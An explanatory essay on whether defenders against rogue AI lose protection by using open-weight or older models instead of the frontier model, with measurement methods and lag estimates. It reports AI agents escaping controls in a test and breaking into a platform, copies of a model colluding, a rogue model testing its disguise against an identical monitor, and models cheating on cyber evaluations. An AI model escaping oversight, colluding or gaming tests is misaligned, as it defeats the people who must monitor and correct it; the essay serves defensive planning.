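# The capability cost of defending against rogue AI with non-frontier models

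## Why a defender would use a model that is not the best

Defence against rogue AI is a young branch of computer security. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its operators did not authorise, against their interests or other people's. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of the research organisation RAND ties the term to a loss-of-control event, in which a system operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. An AI model that breaks into a bank at a criminal's direction is not rogue, because it is doing what its user wants, although many of the same defences apply.

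In July 2026, AI agents escaped their controls in a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defence planning deals with human opponents, whether or not they act for a state. Some months before the break-in, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), had pointed out that a self-directed AI system would have different motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten. Such a system might also copy itself from machine to machine. In the tests behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on tasks that self-replication would require rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. If threats do not work, a defender has to keep the system out, notice it when it gets in, and stop it.

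AI can help with each of these. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case, because a model that can find a weakness in a program is as useful to someone who wants to repair it as to someone who wants to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute calls such abilities dual-use for this reason. AI can also monitor other AI. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor at OpenAI reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After an intrusion, defenders also have to work out what happened and who or what did it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which RAND simulated a meeting of senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack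 by rogue AI agents. Attribution of the attack emerged as a key need.

### The dilemma

The obvious choice for all of this work is the frontier model, the most capable AI model in existence at the time. (The public frontier counts only released models.) As long as the frontier model is sound, it should find more flaws and catch more intrusions than any other model.

A dangerous rogue AI is quite likely to be a frontier model or a close relative of one, since a weak system would do less harm. A defender who relies on copies of the strongest model may therefore be relying on copies of the attacker. If training gave the model a hidden defect or an unwanted goal, every copy has it, and the circumstances that made the attacker go rogue may also make the defending copies go rogue.

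The copies might also cooperate. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from a 2019 technical report, lists the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier. They include similarity (for example, a shared history and shared objectives), a small number of systems, free communication between them, and repeated decisions in which each can observe what the others do. A defender can change several of these conditions without giving up any capability, by restricting what the systems can send each other or by giving them different information. A model with another origin is therefore one safeguard among several, and the others may sacrifice less capability.

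The standard objection to Drexler is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate, whatever their origins, if each gained more from acting together than from exposing the others. Some critics grant that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate, but ask how anyone could use them to hold off a much stronger one. Drexler answers that systems with focused abilities can still do a great deal of defensive preparation if they start early and have plenty of resources. Neither side has an experiment that settles the question for very capable systems.

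A monitor can also miss an attack without having a hidden goal or cooperating with the rogue. Two copies of a model tend to overlook the same things, and a rogue that is a copy of the monitor can test its disguise in private until it no longer notices anything wrong. Axios reports that Anthropic's own monitoring reliably detected 8 of 40 simulated attacks every time and never caught half of them in ten trials. Bad luck can't explain that result. The eight consistent detections mean that each trial caught at least a fifth of the attacks. If every attack had had the same one-in-five chance of being caught in each trial, about four would have escaped all ten, not 20. The monitoring consistently missed these kinds of attack, so an eleventh trial would probably not have helped.

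Research on shared errors gives mixed evidence on whether a model from a different developer would catch mistakes that another model misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from several hundred models, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second, they agreed about 42% of the time, compared with roughly 13% by chance. Having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the second, where the base architecture was known, sharing it was associated with nearly 8 points more. These differences are modest compared with the agreement between unrelated models.

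More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across the subjects of a standard test. A defender who picks the rival model closest in strength to the frontier model gives up the least protection, but that model may also be the most likely to share the frontier model's blind spots.

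Newer work also suggests that models with different developers or family names may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models included GPT-4o, so they were not recent. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi* (2026) had more encouraging results for 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models, so changing the model helped. But models from the same family were not distinguishably more similar than models from different families, so the family name was a poor guide to how much a change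 would help.

None of these experiments included an attacker, and they measured something slightly different from what a defender needs. A defender needs a second model that is right where the strongest model is wrong, and a weak model can make many different mistakes without meeting that need. The results suggest that using a model with a different origin lowers the risk of both models failing together, but nobody can tell from a product name by how much.

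### Three kinds of alternative

A defender who wants something other than the frontier model can look in three places.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. A defender gains independence by running such a model on its own machines, where no developer can remotely alter it, withdraw it or lose control of it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models in early December 2026, a month after its weights became public. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first. However, none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data. Developers sometimes train a model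 on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Without the recipe, a defender cannot rule out that a supposedly unrelated model learned some of its behavior from the model it is meant to check.

The remaining two kinds are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer or its partners. One is the older generation, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, leads the public frontier in Raschka's comparison. An older model cannot contain a flaw introduced in the latest round of training, but it may share one that comes from data or methods the developer has used for years. It is also available only as long as the developer offers it.

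The other kind is the second-tier model, a current closed model that is clearly weaker than the best one and comes from the same developer or another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was an example in late October 2026, when it scored 53 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). A second-tier model from a rival company is more likely to have a separate origin, because a smaller model from the frontier model's own developer may share most of its training.

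These categories describe how a model is accessed and what it is derived from, and they do not correspond closely to strength. In the same October index scores, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 55, ahead of the closed flagships Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each of the alternatives does generally trail whichever model is best at the time, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had advanced the frontier again.

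### What the weaker model costs

People who discuss the price of using a weaker model often run together three quantities that have little to do with each other.

A weaker model usually saves money. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), which Willison gives as half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla found that the best open model in September was three index points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. A company choosing a model for customer service may reasonably decide on this basis alone.

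The capability cost is the protection a defender loses by using a weaker model where the strongest could have done the job. It differs from the capability gap, which is the difference in measured ability between two models at one moment. A three-point gap on an index doesn't measure how many intrusions will go unnoticed, and the same gap may mean no loss of protection on one task and a large loss on another. By Mozilla's own reading of the evidence on task length, either kind of model would do for work that would take a person under eight hours, and the difference showed on tasks of eight to twelve hours. If both models can easily search a log for a known attack pattern, a defender loses nothing by using the weaker one for that task. But if repairing a subtle flaw is slightly too hard for the weaker model, the defender loses everything the stronger model would have achieved.

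The third quantity is the benefit of diversity, which counts in the weaker model's favor. It is the set of attacks that the weaker model catches and the strongest misses, whether because the strongest has an ordinary blind spot or because it has gone wrong. This benefit depends on how the two models' failures overlap, which neither the price list nor the index shows. A cheap, strong model with the same blind spots as the strongest adds almost no diversity benefit.

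### Adding and replacing

How much these quantities matter depends on what the defender does with the strongest model. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, the strongest model misses 10 while it is sound and a weaker one misses 30, giving miss rates of 10% and 30%. A defender who replaces the strongest model with the weaker one lets 20 more attacks through, which is the full capability cost.

Suppose instead that the defender runs both models and acts on an alarm from either. The pair can never miss more attacks than the strongest model misses alone. If the strongest model misses 10 of 100 attacks and the weaker one also misses all 10, adding the weaker model doesn't help. If their failures are unrelated, the weaker model misses 30% of those 10, so the pair misses 3. If the strongest model is compromised and lets all 100 attacks pass, the weaker model still stops 70. The capability gap therefore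 matters even to a defender who keeps using the best model, because the weaker model determines how much protection remains if the best one is compromised.

| | Strongest model sound | Strongest model compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest alone | 10 missed | 100 missed |
| Weaker alone | 30 missed | 30 missed |
| Both, either may raise the alarm | 3 to 10 missed | 30 missed |

On these numbers, adding a second model looks clearly better than replacing the first, and for monitoring alone it often will be. But the table leaves out the second monitor's false alarms, and under a rule like OpenAI's each one either takes up half an hour of a responder's time or halts legitimate work. The table also covers only the case where a compromised model fails to raise an alarm. Some defensive jobs give a model power to act, such as writing the repair for a flaw or holding the passwords needed to isolate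 a machine. A compromised model in one of these jobs can do damage itself, and a second model monitoring it may notice too late. The defender then has to remove the strongest model from the job or let it act only with another model's approval, and either choice means the weaker model's limits affect the work again.

Vermeer sees a similar problem with "hunter/killer AI", a hypothetical tool that would chase a rogue AI from system to system and delete it. The tool would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI and restrained enough to stay under human control, and he suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. But he thinks the defender could have an advantage in computing power, because it could give the tool whole data centres, while a rogue AI would probably have to steal its computing power piece by piece. If more computing power makes a model more capable, this advantage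 could partly make up for using a weaker model.

A defensive portfolio is the set of different models that a defender uses to find flaws, watch for attacks and respond. Its success therefore depends on how large the gap is between those models and the frontier, which tasks the gap affects, and whether it is shrinking fast enough. Raschka estimates that the leading open-weight model is about three months behind the public frontier in general ability, while Barry's estimate for cybersecurity is twice that. A gap on tasks that no defender needs is harmless. A rogue AI that began inside a laboratory might be stronger than any released model, and a defender three months behind the public frontier would then be even further behind the rogue AI. Whether such a delay is tolerable depends on how much more an attacker can do with each month's lead, and that amount can grow even while the delay gets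 shorter.

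## How the distance between two models is measured

The simplest way to compare two models is to give them the same test and subtract one score from the other, but the result can be badly misleading. If the test is too easy or too hard for both models, they get nearly the same score even when one is more capable. The size of the difference can mislead too. One percentage point means little when the models score around 50%, but a model that scores 99% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 98%. Evaluators therefore convert raw scores into measures that are easier to compare across tests. Some express the distance in points on a scale of ability, and others in months.

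### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a statistical method that places test-takers and test questions on a single scale. It comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses it with models in place of students. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task has a difficulty δ (delta). The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

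p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. CAISI starts from a record of how models did on each task and looks for the values of θ and δ that fit the record best.

The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. A fixed difference in ability in the formula multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

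Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks at some level of difficulty, which is odds of 9 to 1. A model 400 points lower has a tenth of those odds, 0.9 to 1, so it solves 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, of the tasks. A model 800 points lower has odds of 0.09 to 1 and solves about 8%.

The same 400-point gap can produce a large or small difference in scores, depending on how hard the test is. If the tasks lie halfway between the two models in difficulty, the stronger model solves 76% and the weaker one 24%. If the tasks are so easy that the stronger model solves 99.9%, the weaker one still solves 99.0%, and most tests have too few tasks to detect the difference. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score this close to the maximum. Similar scores on a saturated test don't show that two models are equally able, because models far apart in ability would also get similar scores.

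The method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. CAISI fitted its scale of overall ability to 35 models and 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and fitted a separate scale for cybersecurity. When it had only some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on a set of hacking puzzles, it used the fitted statistical model to estimate the full score. But a rating based on less data is less certain. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based the cyber rating of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the rating had a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

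### One pair of models, many different gaps

CAISI's July 2026 assessment compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before, with several closed models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest closed model on most tests. The last column below roughly converts each pair of scores into points.

| Test | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Rough gap in points |
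|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions answered | 91.4% | 92.9% | 36 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems answered | 74.5% | 83.0% | 89 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Checks passed after repairing real software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 180 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles solved | 39.3% | 65.6% | 188 |
| ExploitBench | Stages reached in attacks on browser software | 21.4% | 57.2% | 276 |
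| PortBench | Checks passed after rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 300 |

The distance between two models, in points, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their odds. On PortBench, a score of 41.7% corresponds to odds of 0.72 and a score of 80.1% to odds of 4.03, which is 5.6 times as high. The distance between these scores is therefore 300 points.

If ability were a single number, every row would give about the same gap, apart from chance. Chance matters most on GPQA Diamond, where CAISI's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 65 points either way, so the 36-point gap could easily be zero. The gap on PortBench is 300 points, and its uncertainty of about 42 points is much too small to bring it down to the level of GPQA. An overall rating averages tasks like answering science questions, where a defender would lose nothing measurable by using GLM-5.2,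 with tasks like rewriting an insecure program, where the defender would lose a great deal.

The figures in the last column are rough, partly because the conversion starts from averages, while CAISI's own method works task by task. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes a gap look smaller. If half of a test's tasks are very easy and half are very hard, a model that solves 99% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones averages 54.5%. A model 400 points lower would solve 91% and 1%, and average 46%. Converting the two averages gives a gap of only about 60 points instead of 400.

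Some of the scores also measure partial progress instead of solved tasks. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a working attack. A model that can crash the program but can't take control of it still earns some flags, so its odds of earning a flag differ from its odds of completing an attack. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, in which the model runs code of its own choosing. The most cyber-capable models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

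The conversion from scores to points is unreliable when scores are close to 100%. On a set of 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%. Those scores convert to a lead of about 148 points for GLM-5.2, the weaker model, but the standard error on Mythos Preview's score alone is 3.5 percentage points. On another mathematics test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which gives infinite odds and can't be converted to a usable number of points.

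### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anyone who wants to follow the frontier for longer than that has to join old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does so with a relative of CAISI's formula, using the approach developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

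expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is what CAISI's version lacks. It describes how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it differs from test to test.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range. Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model can't get a rating from saturated tests alone.

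The numbers on the scale have no natural meaning. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. It also refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's rating can change even if the model itself stays the same. GPT-5.5 Pro was rated 159.4 in the data behind one Epoch AI analysis and 161.7 in the data behind a later one. Each figure is within the other's margin of error, though the earlier figure is barely within the later one's. A shift of 2.3 points still matters when measuring a gap of eight points.

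Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight model was, on average, eight points behind the best closed model from January to late May 2026. On a test where the frontier model scores 50%, a model eight points behind would be expected to score about 35% if the test had WeirdML's slope and about 16% if it had ARC-AGI's.

Epoch AI also uses the index to measure how fast the frontier moves. It finds that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Among models without such reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. A straight line fits the rise well but not perfectly. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no later model had beaten it by mid-August, when the frontier would have been at about 164.5 if it had followed the trend.

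The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against reading such a line as a speed. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a step depends on the statistical assumptions. Benchmark designers also choose their tests with current models in mind, which the essay suggests could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. These are good reasons not to call one model "twice as capable" as another or treat eight points in 2024 as the same loss as eight points in 2026. They matter less for a prediction that one model will score 35% where another scores 50%, because testers can check it directly.

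Epoch AI also publishes ratings for separate fields, including cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics rating of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general rating of 160. The ratings therefore show which models are unusually good or bad at one field for their general level. They can't show whether mathematics or cybersecurity has advanced faster, because the method scales every field to the general index.

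### Months behind the frontier

Lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and another kind of model reaching it. It is easy to understand and doesn't require deciding how much a one-point difference in score matters, which is probably why governments and journalists prefer it. The most common mistake is to treat lag as the distance to today's best model.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) pairs each leading open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 appeared, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore both 3.4 months and nine points behind. A defender who knew only the time lag might expect the open model to be nearly as good as the attacker's,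 because the lag doesn't show how much the frontier had advanced in those months.

Lag also depends on when it is measured. Yaroslavvb's calculation measures it only on the day an open model comes out, when that model's lag is smallest. The lag then grows as the frontier advances, until someone releases a better open model. For each calendar day, Epoch AI instead takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It then averages the delays between the two dates.

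Under this definition, the lag starts when the frontier moves past a level, while yaroslavvb counts it from when the frontier first reaches that level. Suppose a closed model reaches some level in January, a better one replaces it in March, and an open model matches the January model in May. The lag is two months under this definition and four months under yaroslavvb's.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI refits its index many times on randomly resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits. This rule favors the open model and gives an average lag of four months for early 2026. If Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Dividing the average gap of eight points by the frontier's rise of 14 points a year gives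 about seven months. All three figures come from nearly the same scores. Barry's lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity therefore can't be compared with a four-month lag in general ability without checking that both use the same rule.

### Turning months into ability

A month of lag puts a defender at a greater disadvantage when AI is improving quickly. Time horizons help quantify this because they have natural units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in AISI's tests. Those tasks involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

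Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If they double every T months, the frontier's horizon after t months is its starting value times 2^(t/T). A model with a lag of L months has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago. Dividing one by the other leaves

frontier horizon / lagging horizon = 2^(L/T)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. At that rate, the frontier model's time horizon is 1.8 times that of a defender's model four months behind, and 2.8 times that of one seven months behind. If the frontier model can reliably do tasks that take an expert two hours, the defender's model can reliably do tasks of about 67 minutes with a four-month lag, or about 43 minutes with a seven-month lag.

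Other groups have found similar doubling times with different tasks. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Lyptus Research tested models on offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, which makes its horizons longer than AISI's, so only the growth rates are comparable.

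| Doubling time | Factor behind at a 4-month lag | Factor behind at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4.2 months | 1.9 | 3.2 |

A constant lag in months therefore produces a growing capability gap when progress speeds up. If a defender stayed seven months behind while the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, the gap would grow from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.8. To keep it at 1.8, the defender would have to cut the lag to about four months.

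These calculations depend on the doubling time, which is hard to estimate. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, did much better than either the eight-month or the 4.7-month trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Its tests had also become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If a defender's lag spans such a jump, the formula gives too small a factor.

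Like a gap on an index, the factor doesn't translate directly into missed attacks. It may not matter on short jobs, but on a job near the limit of current ability, a short lag can determine whether a model succeeds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks, with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. By the start of December, two of its successors had broken in on every run they completed, a change that a smooth curve of doublings doesn't describe very well.

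### What can distort the comparison

Every measure so far is based on test scores, and the conditions of a test can favor one kind of model over another. Some of these distortions make weaker models look better than they are.

Public test questions can leak into training data, and developers can also tune a model towards well-known tests without copying the questions. Both practices raise a model's score more than its ability. Closed models can be affected too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and says a plausible reason is that they are tuned more heavily to public benchmarks. If so, an index built mostly from public tests understates the gap. GLM-5.2 trails by the widest margin in the table above on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. That margin may partly reflect the fact that the test is private, as well as a harder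 kind of work.

Hosting can work in the opposite direction, because a poorly installed open-weight model looks weaker than it is. Specialists at the developer or its partners set up a closed model to run well, while an open-weight model depends on whoever installs it. Many hosts also compress models, storing each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve the same compressed version to its customers. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing the scores that Z.ai had reported on two tests.

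Small choices in testing still affected the scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 24% in the joint assessment with the UK institute later that month, a difference of about 25 points on the 400-point scale. AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and probably underestimated them slightly as a result. A defender might do better or worse than these scores, depending on how skilled its team is.

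The measured distance between two models also depends on how many tokens an AI agent may read and write during a task. Evaluators cap this number to control costs and keep results comparable. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million, especially for recent models, which AISI finds gain the most from higher limits. A low cap therefore tends to hide part of a new model's advantage over an older one. But without any cap, the best models succeeded so often on AISI's shorter tests that it could not calculate a time horizon for them.

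AISI reported in July 2026 that changing the cap also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The doubling time in the 2^(L/T) formula therefore depends partly on the evaluator's budget. None of these scores accounts for differences in price per token. A defender who pays half as much per token for the weaker model can let it use twice as many tokens for the same money.

Cheating also makes the measured gap between models less certain. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a way around a task gets credit for a skill it may not have, which inflates its score. The amount of inflation could differ between models, so cheating could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

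The distortion that matters most for defence against rogue AI comes from safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many also run separate software that screens for dangerous use of their closed models. Hacking skills are dual-use, so this screening can also block legitimate security work. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the screening switched off, and GLM-5.2 had no such screening. Every model kept the refusals it had learned in training, but these did little to hold back GLM-5.2, which never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks in a separate test of safeguards.

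Whether CAISI's figures give the right gap depends on who is using the closed model. An ordinary company gets the public version, which includes screening. On some security tasks, that version may be no more useful than an open-weight model that scores far lower in the table, so the company would see a smaller gap than CAISI measured. But a rogue AI running on stolen or hijacked computers might have no screening, and the versions CAISI tested are the better guide to what it could do.

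## How far open-weight models trail

Measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Most of the disagreement is about which tasks to count and how far to trust public tests.

### General ability

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice with its capabilities index. In October 2025, it found an average lag of three months, or about seven points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. From January to late May 2026, the average was four months, or eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

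The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule for catching up. Comparing only the best estimates in the ratings that Epoch AI published with it can give a longer lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a rating of 151.6, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. On the best estimates alone, it was therefore between five and eight months behind. But its margin of error ran from 148 to 159 and overlapped even with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, so the ratings are too uncertain to give the lag to the nearest month.

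CAISI estimated that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed by eight months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. All models had the same token limits and the same scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rating of 800 points, compared with 1260 for GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be expected to succeed about 39% of the time.

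Other tests of the same model gave very different lags.

| Test | Closed model that DeepSeek V4 Pro resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb reads it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
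| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

### Why one model has five different lags

The results on individual tests explain much of the spread. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. But on CAISI's hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The measured lag will therefore be longer on a set of tests with more hacking and less mathematics.

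CAISI is a US government body, and it was rating a Chinese competitor to American models, partly on tests the public can't see. Critics could object that it may have chosen tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and didn't select any of them based on results.

The reply rules out cherry-picking after the event, but a set of tests chosen in advance can still be lopsided. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight. The three mathematics tests, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, share a fifth of the weight. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so each of those tests carries about a fifth, and the model did poorly on both. An equally defensible weighting could easily have produced a lag of six months or ten.

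The gap also appears on a test that CAISI didn't write. The ARC Prize Foundation, an independent non-profit, produces the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The gap was about as wide on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs, where they scored 44% and 78%. For a defender, CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate than DeepSeek's, because the fields in which the model trailed furthest include the ones defenders need.

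The developers of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench also keep the questions private. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months on the nine public ones. For each benchmark, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50%, to when an open model first passed the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months.

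The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. The largest developers of closed models may also have more varied training data and more feedback from paying customers, which would help their models answer unfamiliar questions.

But the private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store any data, and a faulty installation there would lower the open models' scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its closed models. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones. The first model to pass a given score is often a little lucky, so closed models get more chances to pass it first. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the effect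 of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject matter.

Even with these reservations, the private figure is the better guide for a defender, because defense involves material that no developer could have trained a model on, such as the layout of a particular company's network or a flaw that nobody has found yet. If open models do worse on material they haven't seen, they will do worse at defense too.

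### Short cyber tasks and long attacks

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on cybersecurity. One part had 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at each task.

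Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model in cybersecurity, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. In AISI's internal tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

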